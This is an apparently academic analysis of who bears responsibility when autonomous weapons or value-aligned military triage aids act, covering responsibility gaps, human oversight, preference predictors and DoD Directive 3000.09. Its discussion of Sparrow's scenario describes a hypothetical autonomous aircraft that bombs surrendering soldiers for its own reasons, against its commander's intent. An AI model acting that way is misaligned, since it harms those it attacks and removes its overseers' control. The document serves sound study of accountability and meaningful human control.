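| Some people made worse off | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but does so by putting a million people in greater danger for the sake of the rest. Critics think killer robots similarly protect one side's soldiers at the expense of the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller reply that robots could resemble the third policy, under which nobody is worse off. They require that civilians face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They admit that whether robots would meet the first requirement is a deep and difficult question.

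The argument is persuasive about what is permissible but much less useful for deciding who is to blame. It also implies a surprisingly strict test for triage. An aid set to favour friendly casualties might save more lives overall than unaided medics do, perhaps because it judges wounds better, but still give wounded enemies a worse chance than a human medic would. Such an aid would fail the test because it follows the second policy.

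Simpson and Müller are less convincing about respect. They expect that as robots become familiar, the sense that it is disrespectful to let them kill will fade, as happened with artillery. But an act can still be disrespectful after people get used to it. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) later made respect central to the case against these weapons, and that case does not depend on there being a responsibility gap.

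### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is some order for which the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation where the commander gave it, and in none where the commander did not. An officer who orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time has this control, just as they would if they gave the order to a reliable human pilot.

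An officer who orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether anyone is put at risk, because without the order there would have been no bombing. The officer does not control which target the weapon bombs, since in a similar situation it might have bombed another, or none. Himmelreich compares the officer to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for having no control over which captive dies.

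Unlike the killer, the officer may not intend harm, so Himmelreich adds another case. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk and may owe the families an apology. Whether the leader is also to blame depends on the evidence and how carefully they weighed it.

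This is the best reply to the argument from control, because it grants that responsibility requires control and uses a demanding definition of it. But it mostly establishes that the commander must answer for the decision, and a culpability gap could remain if taking the risk was reasonable. Himmelreich also largely sets aside the knowledge requirement. In his version, the drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, a familiar failure that any officer should expect. Sparrow's aircraft recognises the surrender and bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own. If nobody could have foreseen that a weapon might do this, the officer controlled the risk without knowing what it was, and ignorance might be an excuse.

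### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard, a philosopher of technology, rejects the conclusion outright. His 2020 reply to Matthias treats moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new kinds of technology. Oimann names him as one of the few writers on this subject to separate the different meanings of responsibility, such as whether an act reflects someone's character, whether they must give reasons for it, and whether others may resent them for it. Proving that a robot cannot be punished rules out only some of these kinds of responsibility.

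People are flexible in how they hold one another responsible, but this doesn't quite answer the argument. Sparrow wants someone who deserves blame for the dead soldiers, and a society that changed its practices until it no longer missed such a person would still not have found one. The disagreement is partly about what blame is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to an older dispute over how much the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude, should count in a theory of responsibility. If being responsible just means being a fitting target of those feelings, then who counts as responsible depends largely on which targets people can learn to accept.

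Some others who deny the gap point out that somebody in the chain, such as a software engineer, always had duties and may have neglected them. Oimann objects that a duty to design a weapon well is not the same as responsibility for its use on a given day, and that a manufacturer's liability for a faulty rifle has never excused the soldier who fires it. Oimann adds that the line between design and use is less clear for autonomous weapons, because developers make in advance some of the targeting decisions that users used to make.

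### The wish to blame someone

The legal philosopher John Danaher accepts the gap and adds that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If robots cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, that desire will have no appropriate target. Danaher calls this a "retribution gap". People may then punish a scapegoat, or lose trust in a legal system that repeatedly punishes no one.

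Danaher's argument shows that more is at stake if the premises are true, and it disputes none of them. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the desire for retribution does not justify retribution when there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people should take responsibility for managing that desire. This seems ethically right, but it would be little comfort to a junior officer facing an angry public.

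Kneer and Christen tested what people do feel, using a story closely based on Sparrow's. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were. The researchers recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers.

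Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or a robot did it. They held the human pilot more responsible than the robot, and held the general more responsible for sending a robot than for sending a human. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the distance between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

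| Country | Participants | Human pilot held more responsible than robot pilot | General held more responsible with robot than with human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

So only some of the responsibility moved up the chain of command. People held the general who sent the robot less responsible than they held a human pilot. They also held the robot responsible, and its average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan. This went against Sparrow's prediction that people would "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine.

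When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the team with a robot. They take this as support for Danaher, since people who saw a responsibility gap should have given very low ratings to both members of the robot team. The support is indirect, because participants were asked about responsibility and not whether they wanted anyone punished. Finding no significant difference among 307 people is also weaker evidence than showing that the two teams' average ratings are equal. Kneer and Christen want further tests with other stories and a wider range of cultures.

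A commander or a manufacturer might escape blame if people are willing to blame the machine, so both have a reason to encourage this. None of this settles who deserves blame.

### What a value profile changes

A value profile bears most directly on the premise that no human can predict or control what the system will aim at. The weapon in Sparrow's story forms and revises its own values, whereas a value-aligned aid takes its target values from people, and someone chooses to put them in the system. Simpson and Müller conjecture that engineers and operators lose the control needed for responsibility once a system can decide on its own ends. An aid that runs on an approved profile does not decide on its own ends, at least where the profile sets them.

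In the case of the two casualties, suppose the configuring authority gave affiliation enough weight to rank the friendly soldier first, and that a lower weight would have ranked the enemy fighter first. If the aid follows its settings reliably, the authority's choice passes Himmelreich's test for the ranking of these two patients, whereas an officer's order to patrol does not pass it for any one target. The authority could still say it did not know the weight would have this effect, but that excuse is weak if a few trial runs would have shown it.

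A profile doesn't stop an aid from getting the facts wrong. If the software underestimates the enemy's wounds, it can rank the friendly soldier first even under a profile that nobody would object to. Himmelreich's drone makes the same kind of error when it mistakes surrendering soldiers for a target. If the developer tested the aid properly and the medic had no time to check, there may be nobody to blame.

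The aid may also have the facts right and fail to apply the profile, as even the best system in the triage tests by Hu and colleagues sometimes did. The authority then controls the odds of failure but not any single choice. Matthias would say that we can't tell from the success rate who is responsible for the failures. Himmelreich has a better answer here, which is that whoever knew the rate and approved the aid anyway took the risk and can be asked to justify it. If nobody measured the rate, that looks more like negligence than a responsibility gap. A real gap requires a failure that careful testing would not have revealed, or one so rare that accepting it was reasonable. The model's own defaults are a likely source of the first kind of failure, since its users may never have thought to test them.

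The difficulty remains even if a medic approves each recommendation. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft that an AI display wrongly marked as a foe. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, where requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the software's purpose. DARPA's soldiers with limited medical training are in much the same position. They can refuse the aid's advice, but they may not know when they should, which is why they have the aid.

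## Whether matching a person's values makes the decision theirs

If the medic who accepted the aid's advice had little chance to question it, the person whose values the aid copied can look like the real author of the choice. Suppose that the profile in the two-casualty case came from an army surgeon, who answered the researchers' questions two years earlier. The aid put the friendly soldier first, and the enemy fighter died while the surgeon was asleep on another continent. A tempting argument makes the choice the surgeon's all the same:

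1. The aid chose as the surgeon would have chosen, and for the surgeon's reasons.
2. A choice that a person would have made, for the reasons they would have had, is that person's choice.
3. People are responsible for their own choices, so the surgeon is responsible for this one.

The first premise is often false because aids depart from their profiles. Engineers may fix that, but the second premise would be doubtful even for an aid that matched the person's values perfectly.

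### Tracking and tracing

A system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour is suitably connected to human reasons and human agents. Campaigners and diplomats adopted this standard in the debate over autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built an account of it from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to decisions that people make through machines.

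Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Giving the right answers is not enough. They describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It did well on those pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the surgeon's reasons, a triage aid would have to change its ranking whenever a change in the wounds or in the surgeon's values would have led the surgeon to change theirs.

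A good profile could pass this test. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer, a programmer or a legislator rather than the operator's, and they need not be good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the system still tracks the commander's reasons. But somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant in a given setting, and measuring the surgeon cannot settle that.

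*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can respond perfectly to someone's immediate intentions and still fail to respond to the more distant aims behind them. The paper also reports an argument that tracking should follow the reasons people ought to act on, not whatever moves them. That argument is awkward for a value profile, which researchers infer from what moves people. The surgeon's answers may reveal a preference for friendly soldiers that the surgeon disapproves of and deliberately resists on the ward, and an aid built from those answers would have the preference but not the resistance.

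The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one person has both kinds of understanding. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders know they will have to answer for it but overestimate the weapon. Since nobody meets the whole condition, there is a responsibility gap.

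A value-aligned aid can track the surgeon's reasons closely and still fail on tracing in much the same way. The surgeon has never seen the software and does not know that anyone is using it tonight. The medic expects to answer for the patient but sees only a name on the screen. The commander approved some settings without learning what they would do, and the developer knows the error rates but regards their use as the customer's business. A more accurate profile would not help, because nobody involved has the understanding that tracing requires. Training the commander might supply it, but then the choice would trace to the commander rather than the surgeon.

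Tracking and tracing are necessary conditions for control, but a system that met both might still be out of control in some other way. Tracing requires someone to understand the aid, but it doesn't require them to have much power over it. A person could know exactly what an aid will do, and expect to be blamed for it, yet be unable to switch it off.

### Predicting, choosing and authorising

A decision that matches a person's values isn't necessarily theirs, because predicting a choice, making it and authorising someone else to make it can happen separately. A waiter who knows a regular customer well may correctly predict that she will order the fish, but she makes the choice only when she orders it. She might also authorise him in advance by telling him to bring whatever he thinks she would like. If he brings the fish without being asked and charges her for it, he can't justify the charge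 by proving that she would have ordered it.

Authorising can also create responsibility without any resemblance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has to answer for the result and cannot blame the coin, even though the coin has no values that could match theirs. Resemblance is therefore not necessary for responsibility, and the waiter's case suggests that it is not sufficient either.

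### When a patient cannot choose

Medicine has long based some decisions on what patients would have wanted. When patients lose the capacity to decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative, often decides for them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on that decision. Even if the factual question were answered perfectly, the moral claim would still need to be defended.

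Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes a small 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with better predictions, so talking may help in some settings.

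In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) then tried replacing the relatives' predictions with a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%.

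That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a match makes a decision someone's own. The rule used no information about any particular patient. If a match were enough, most decisions made for patients by following an opinion poll would count as the patients' own.

The philosophers respond to this worry by proposing better data. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a system called the P4, a language model fine-tuned on one patient's own material, such as emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical cases. They argue that because this evidence comes from the patient, the predictions would reflect that patient's reasons and values more directly than demographic averages do. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference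 Prediction* (2026), the same group cites a preliminary system of this type, built by other researchers with a different method, that reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is about as accurate as relatives are, although the studies used different scenarios.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that personal data do not guarantee a personal answer. If the patient once wrote clearly about the treatment in question, the family can read those words and see when and to whom the patient wrote them. If the patient never did, the model relies on patterns from its general training, yet its output still sounds like the patient. Marchegiani prefers software that finds the relevant passages and shows them word for word. The objection is stronger against a triage profile, which records far less about a person than years of emails do. Where the surgeon's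 answers don't cover a case, the model's defaults determine the choice, and even the first premise of the tempting argument fails.

Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that giving a patient the treatment they would have picked is not the same as respecting their autonomy. Suppose a doctor correctly guesses that a competent patient would prefer a placebo and secretly gives them one. The treatment fits the patient's values, but the patient did not choose it. Annoni thinks preference predictors may still be worth having because using them can honour a patient's identity and relieve the family's burden.

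In their reply, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp and colleagues accept that the secret placebo is wrong but deny that it shows anything about unconscious patients. They argue that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. A competent person's actual decision takes priority, followed by instructions left in advance, and then by what others can infer about the person's values. Doctors already treat unconscious people in emergencies without consent, and few people think this is disrespectful.

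The reply is convincing for the unconscious patient, who can no longer be asked. It does not support the tempting argument, because the surgeon in the two-casualty case is competent and has not made a decision about these two people. Earp and colleagues rank an inference about someone's values as a last resort for when the person cannot choose, and that ranking does not make the inference a choice.

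Medicine also differs from triage in whose life is at stake. Doctors care what an unconscious patient would have wanted because patients have a special claim to decide what happens to their own bodies. The surgeon has no such claim over the enemy fighter. Even an aid that copied the surgeon perfectly would be applying the surgeon's values to the fighter's survival, without anyone having consulted the fighter's own values. Any authority the choice had would come from the surgeon's or commander's position, or from the rules they were both under, and not from the accuracy of the copy.

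Even the predictor's supporters want people to make the decision. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies that keep relatives and the medical team responsible for treatment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea of a predictor. Yet a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, using the prediction as evidence. Nobody in this debate suggests blaming the patient if the family relies on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

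### Digital duplicates

A more complete copy of a person might seem to have a better claim to act as that person. John Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicate" for an AI system that partly recreates a particular individual. Earp and colleagues describe their proposed predictor as a "digital psychological twin". By comparison, a value profile with a handful of settings duplicates very little of the person.

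Some models built on richer data predict people's answers fairly well. Earp and colleagues cite a project in which researchers gave language models interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a social survey as those people. The models matched the participants' answers about 85% as consistently as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani points out that the models were given the full transcripts as input, so the result may not carry over to a model fine-tuned on scattered personal data. The participants' own answers also changed somewhat over the two weeks, so an aid that reproduced the surgeon's answers exactly might be more consistent than the surgeon.

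Danaher and Nyholm propose minimal conditions under which using a duplicate is acceptable. The person should give informed consent to its being created and to its continued use. It should do some good, its users should be open about what it is, and somebody should take precautions against harm. The situation also should not call for the real person's presence. These conditions cover whether people may use a duplicate, not who is responsible for what it does. The requirement of continuing consent is still useful here because people's views can change. The surgeon may have changed their mind about enemy wounded since answering the questions, and a profile that nobody updates would keep applying the old view.

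A duplicate could also follow someone's preferences about patients but violate their preferences about machines. The philosopher Jakob Mainz has raised a related objection to preference predictors, which is that people care how others work out their wishes as well as what those wishes are. The surgeon might want more seriously wounded patients to be treated first and also believe that software should never make that decision. If a system had data on both views and acted only on the first, it would not be choosing as the surgeon would have.

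### Who gets the credit and the blame

People seem to regard a personalised system's output as more the user's own, at least when the output is good. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), gave people in four countries a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post unaided, used a standard language model, or used one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information that helped many people or disinformation that could harm them. Each participant read one version and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

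The researchers ran the experiment between July and September 2023 and analysed answers from 1,802 people. The table shows how many more points Robin received for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

| Country | Participants | Difference in credit | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | +14.3 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| United States | 463 | +17.6 | −2.7 (not significant) |
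| China | 603 | +5.1 (not significant) | +5.3 |
| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 | +3.7 (not significant) |

Personalisation clearly raised credit in three of the countries. In Britain, America and China, Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as for writing the post unaided. (A programming error spoiled the unaided condition in Singapore.) Personalisation had little effect on blame. The one significant difference, in China, disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. But British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for using none.

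Many participants thought Robin should have checked the post. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." On this view, people are to blame for using the tool carelessly, and it matters little whose style or values the tool reflects. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar rise in credit for paintings in two British studies with 774 participants. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by contrast, users felt more strongly that a text was theirs when they had more control over the interaction and the content.

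Robin both supplies the profile and operates the aid, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge a surgeon who was absent when someone else used an aid based on their profile. Earp and colleagues suggest that some participants may have suspected a personalised model of repeating errors or biases in Robin's earlier work. That suspicion would also be a natural reason to blame an absent surgeon, but nobody asked the participants about it. The results do not support the idea that resemblance alone attracts blame.

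### Sources who did not know, and sources who agreed

A developer might build a profile from a surgeon's old case notes without telling the surgeon. The surgeon then neither controls nor knows about the aid's choices, and bears no moral responsibility for the enemy fighter's death, just as a perfect forgery of someone's signature does not commit them to a contract. Readers of the notes might still criticise the surgeon's values or past decisions, but they would be criticising the surgeon's own conduct, not the aid's choices. The surgeon would have a complaint against the developer.

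For patients who lost capacity before anyone could ask them, Earp and colleagues list several possible policies without choosing among them. A hospital could ask a relative for permission, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or not use the predictor at all. Going ahead without consent is partly excusable when the patient cannot be asked and the purpose is the patient's own care. Neither excuse applies to a triage profile, because the person it is based on can usually be asked and the profile is not used for that person's own care.

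The surgeon's consent matters, but how much depends on what the surgeon agreed to. Answering questions for a research study is not agreeing to a deployed aid, and approving an aid for training exercises does not cover its use on prisoners of war. Even full consent mainly means that the developer does not wrong the surgeon by using the profile. It does not permit anyone to put the enemy fighter second, because the surgeon had no authority to permit that.

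An aid that uses a profile averaged over many people may not reproduce any one person's choice. In the simplified calculation used earlier, the friendly soldier ranks first once the weight on affiliation passes about 0.29. If eight of ten experts would set it at 0.2 and the other two at 0.8, the average is 0.32. The aid then treats the friendly soldier first, although eight of the ten experts would have treated the enemy fighter first. Matching the largest cluster of experts would avoid this result. Each expert contributed to the average, but none could have known from their own answers what it would recommend, and the decision to use an average was not theirs.

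### The case for holding the source responsible

The best candidate for blame is an expert who knew what the profile was for. If the surgeon agreed to supply the values for every medic in the army, understood how the aid would use them, and expected lives to depend on the answers, few people would have more influence over who received treatment first. A senior doctor who writes a hospital's triage guideline has to answer for a bad guideline, even when a junior colleague applies it years later. Being asleep when the aid was used would not excuse the surgeon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the case of a drunk driver, who may be in no state to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive. Responsibility for the enemy fighter's death might similarly trace back to the surgeon's decision to take part.

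This argument is serious, and it does give the surgeon some responsibility. The surgeon had a duty to answer honestly and carefully, and to mention any prejudice they knew of that might affect the results. A surgeon who answered flippantly, or deliberately let contempt for enemy wounded shape the answers, would share the blame for what followed.

But the comparison with a guideline is imperfect. A guideline's author writes the rule, can read it before anyone uses it, and recommends it as the right thing to do. The surgeon only said what they would do in a few dozen imagined cases. Researchers chose the attributes and the scoring, a developer chose the formula, and a commander decided to use the result. The drunk driver, unlike the surgeon, decided to take the car out. If the surgeon had no say in the finished profile and couldn't withdraw it, holding them responsible for each choice would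 be close to the "blank check" responsibility of an officer who agrees in advance to answer for whatever a robot does.

The surgeon's share of responsibility grows if they review the finished profile, see how it ranks realistic cases, and recommend it for use. By then, the match in values no longer affects how responsible they are, because a colleague with different values who had reviewed and recommended the same profile would be just as responsible for it. The same holds for DARPA's example of a colonel who runs a combat hospital with an aid tuned to the colonel's own values. The colonel would still have to answer for the aid if they knowingly kept a predecessor's profile running instead.

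## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an internal order that binds the whole department, including the armed forces, and it replaced a 2012 directive with the same number. It doesn't mention value profiles, so whether a commander who sets one has exercised the necessary judgment depends on how its very general wording is interpreted.

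### The standard and the duty of care

The directive's central requirement is that the armed forces design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A weapon can meet this requirement even if the officer using it never looks at the settings. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon has a separate duty to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A commander who launches a well-designed weapon on a profile they have not read may therefore breach the directive even if the weapon complies with it.

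The glossary's 17 terms include neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". The Department of Defense instead sets requirements that must be met before anyone uses the weapon. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data.

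The department wants to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level. These are uses of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It adds that the acceptable level is not the lowest possible one, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Some wrongful deaths will therefore be consistent with the policy, much as Simpson and Müller accept that a properly built bridge may still fall in an exceptional flood.

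The duty of care clearly covers the operator. It also covers a commander who approves a profile and orders the weapon into action. If a staff office approved the profile and a different officer gave the order, it is less clear that the office "directed the use" of the weapon. A private developer is bound only indirectly, through the military services that commission and test its work. The directive gives the profile source no role unless that person is also the commander or the operator.

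### Who selects the target

A weapon that can select and engage its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual targets or a "specific target group". The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a certain model.

A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and choose when to fire. Suppose an operator selects five vehicles and the weapon has ammunition for three. A value profile's settings for risk to bystanders and risk to friendly troops could determine which three it hits. With another profile, the weapon would kill different people, yet it would arguably still be semi-autonomous because the operator had selected all five vehicles.

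The classification determines who examines the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed it.

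Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do certain autonomous ones, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

Much depends on how the armed forces *intend* to use a weapon. Some weapons that can act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the department can fix this problem by updating its definitions. Outsiders have little chance to learn from past decisions what the reviewers regard as appropriate. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the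 directive an inadequate response to several problems, including accountability.

### Which decision aids the directive covers

The directive applies to weapon systems and the use of force. It excludes unarmed vehicles and aircraft, systems that are not weapons, and "cyberspace capabilities", whether or not they are autonomous. The cases below show how this scope applies to four kinds of value-aligned aid.

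| System | Does the directive apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Triage aid | No | It is not a weapon system |
| Cyber-defense aid | No | The exclusion covers all cyberspace capabilities |
| Targeting aid | Sometimes | It applies if the aid is part of a weapon system, but probably not if the aid is separate planning software |
| Weapon that acts on a profile | Yes | The weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets and semi-autonomous if an operator selects them |

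The published uses of DARPA's In the Moment program, battlefield triage and more recently cybersecurity, therefore fall largely outside the directive. In the two-casualty case, the aid's ranking may decide whether the enemy fighter lives, but leaving him untreated is not a use of force. Oddly, the directive covers a robot that fires rubber bullets, because it extends to non-lethal force, but not software that determines who gets the last unit of blood. Medical and legal duties still bind the medic, but the directive does not require anyone to show that the medic could exercise any particular level of judgment over the aid.

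The targeting aid is the hardest to classify. If a weapon's own software points out possible targets and leaves the choice to the operator, that is a semi-autonomous function and the directive applies. But a program that lists targets for tomorrow's operation might run on a planner's laptop, unconnected to any weapon. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which suggests that the directive mostly doesn't cover such planning now.

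If a weapon acts on a profile, it is unclear whether a new profile makes it a new weapon. An approved autonomous weapon needs a fresh senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. A commander who changes one setting has not obviously changed the algorithm. Yet in the earlier triage calculation, moving the weight on affiliation from 0.25 to 0.35 put a different patient first, and a small change to a weapon's profile could just as easily change what it fires at.

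The rules on testing may be more useful here than the rules on approval. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Pentagon's testing director can require more tests for each new "operating state", which the Department of Defense defines as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A value profile is a list of numbers that the system runs on, so it would fit that definition reasonably well. But if every new profile needed its own tests, commanders would lose much of the flexibility that made DARPA want adjustable settings. A sensible compromise might be to test a range of profiles in advance and let commanders choose only from that range.

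### Judgment exercised in advance

A commander who sets a profile has made a judgment. It may be a judgment over the use of force, or only over settings that will later affect a use of force.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, and the case for the first view starts there. Nobody has to intervene after such a weapon is activated, so any judgment people exercise over it must come earlier. Even senior officers have missed this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by a Washington think tank while the 2012 directive was in force, calls him "simply wrong".

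The directive also measures a weapon's behaviour against the intentions of its commander and operator. A 2018 US working paper for UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons similarly stressed that machines should carry out commanders' intent. A profile could state that intent more precisely than most orders do. It could specify, as a number, how much military advantage the commander would give up to spare one bystander, which an order to "minimise civilian harm" leaves open.

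Under the directive, the intentions a weapon carries out have to be those of the commander or the operator. A weapon might match a respected retired officer's answers almost perfectly, but that would be no evidence that it did what the current commander intended, unless that commander had knowingly adopted the retired officer's priorities. A test of how closely a weapon matches a person's profile may therefore look much like a test of compliance with the directive, but it measures something different.

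The commander also has to understand what the settings do. Suppose a commander sets a high aversion to risk, believing that the weapon will hold its fire when the outcome is uncertain. But the developer, like the triage researchers, has defined risk aversion as preferring outcomes that vary less, so the weapon selects a strike that is almost certain to kill two bystanders over one that would probably kill nobody but might kill ten. Although the weapon followed its profile exactly, the strike could still count as an unintended engagement, because the test is what the commander intended.

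### Judgment about a particular attack

On the other reading, somebody must exercise judgment about the particular use of force. The Department of Defense wants operators to be able to make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets", and nobody can make an informed decision about a target months before it appears. The facts that make an attack wrong are often local and recent. For example, a profile approved in spring doesn't reflect that families moved into a building in summer.

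In its strict form, this reading would require a person to approve every target. That may be a good moral rule, but it can't be what the directive means, because it would prohibit the weapons that the senior officials are supposed to review and the defensive systems that the department exempts from review.

A weaker form is more plausible. Some commander must decide on the specific operation, knowing roughly where and when the weapon will act and against what, and must judge that the profile suits those conditions. Suppose a commander approves a profile in May for attacks on supply convoys in open desert. In August, another officer launches the same weapon with the same profile over a town. If judgment in advance is always enough, the May approval covers the August launch. Under the weaker form, the second officer must judge whether settings chosen for an empty desert suit a place where people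 live.

The weaker reading fits the text better. It explains why a weapon must stay within limits of time and area, and it agrees with the duty of care, which applies to whoever authorises a use as well as whoever first approved the settings. So setting a profile can be part of the required judgment, but it seems unlikely to be all of it. Both readings leave open whether the weapon responds to the right moral reasons, which advocates of meaningful human control would ask.

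Commanders will be tempted to do as much of the judging as possible beforehand, because modern operations move quickly. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, though people may have had longer to think about each one, since many of them work on targets at the same time. Even if a person approves every attack at that pace, each approval may involve very little judgment about the target.

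### The Pentagon's AI principles

The directive also holds any AI in a weapon to five ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. Their wording is not limited to weapons, so they are more relevant to a triage aid than the standard on the use of force is.

Under the "responsible" principle, the department's personnel will exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. This covers more of the process than the duty of care does. An official who chose the attributes for a profile would be taking part in development, even if they never authorised its use. However, the principle assigns responsibility to "DoD personnel" as a body without dividing it among them, and it leaves out the contractor's engineers and any profile source from outside the department.

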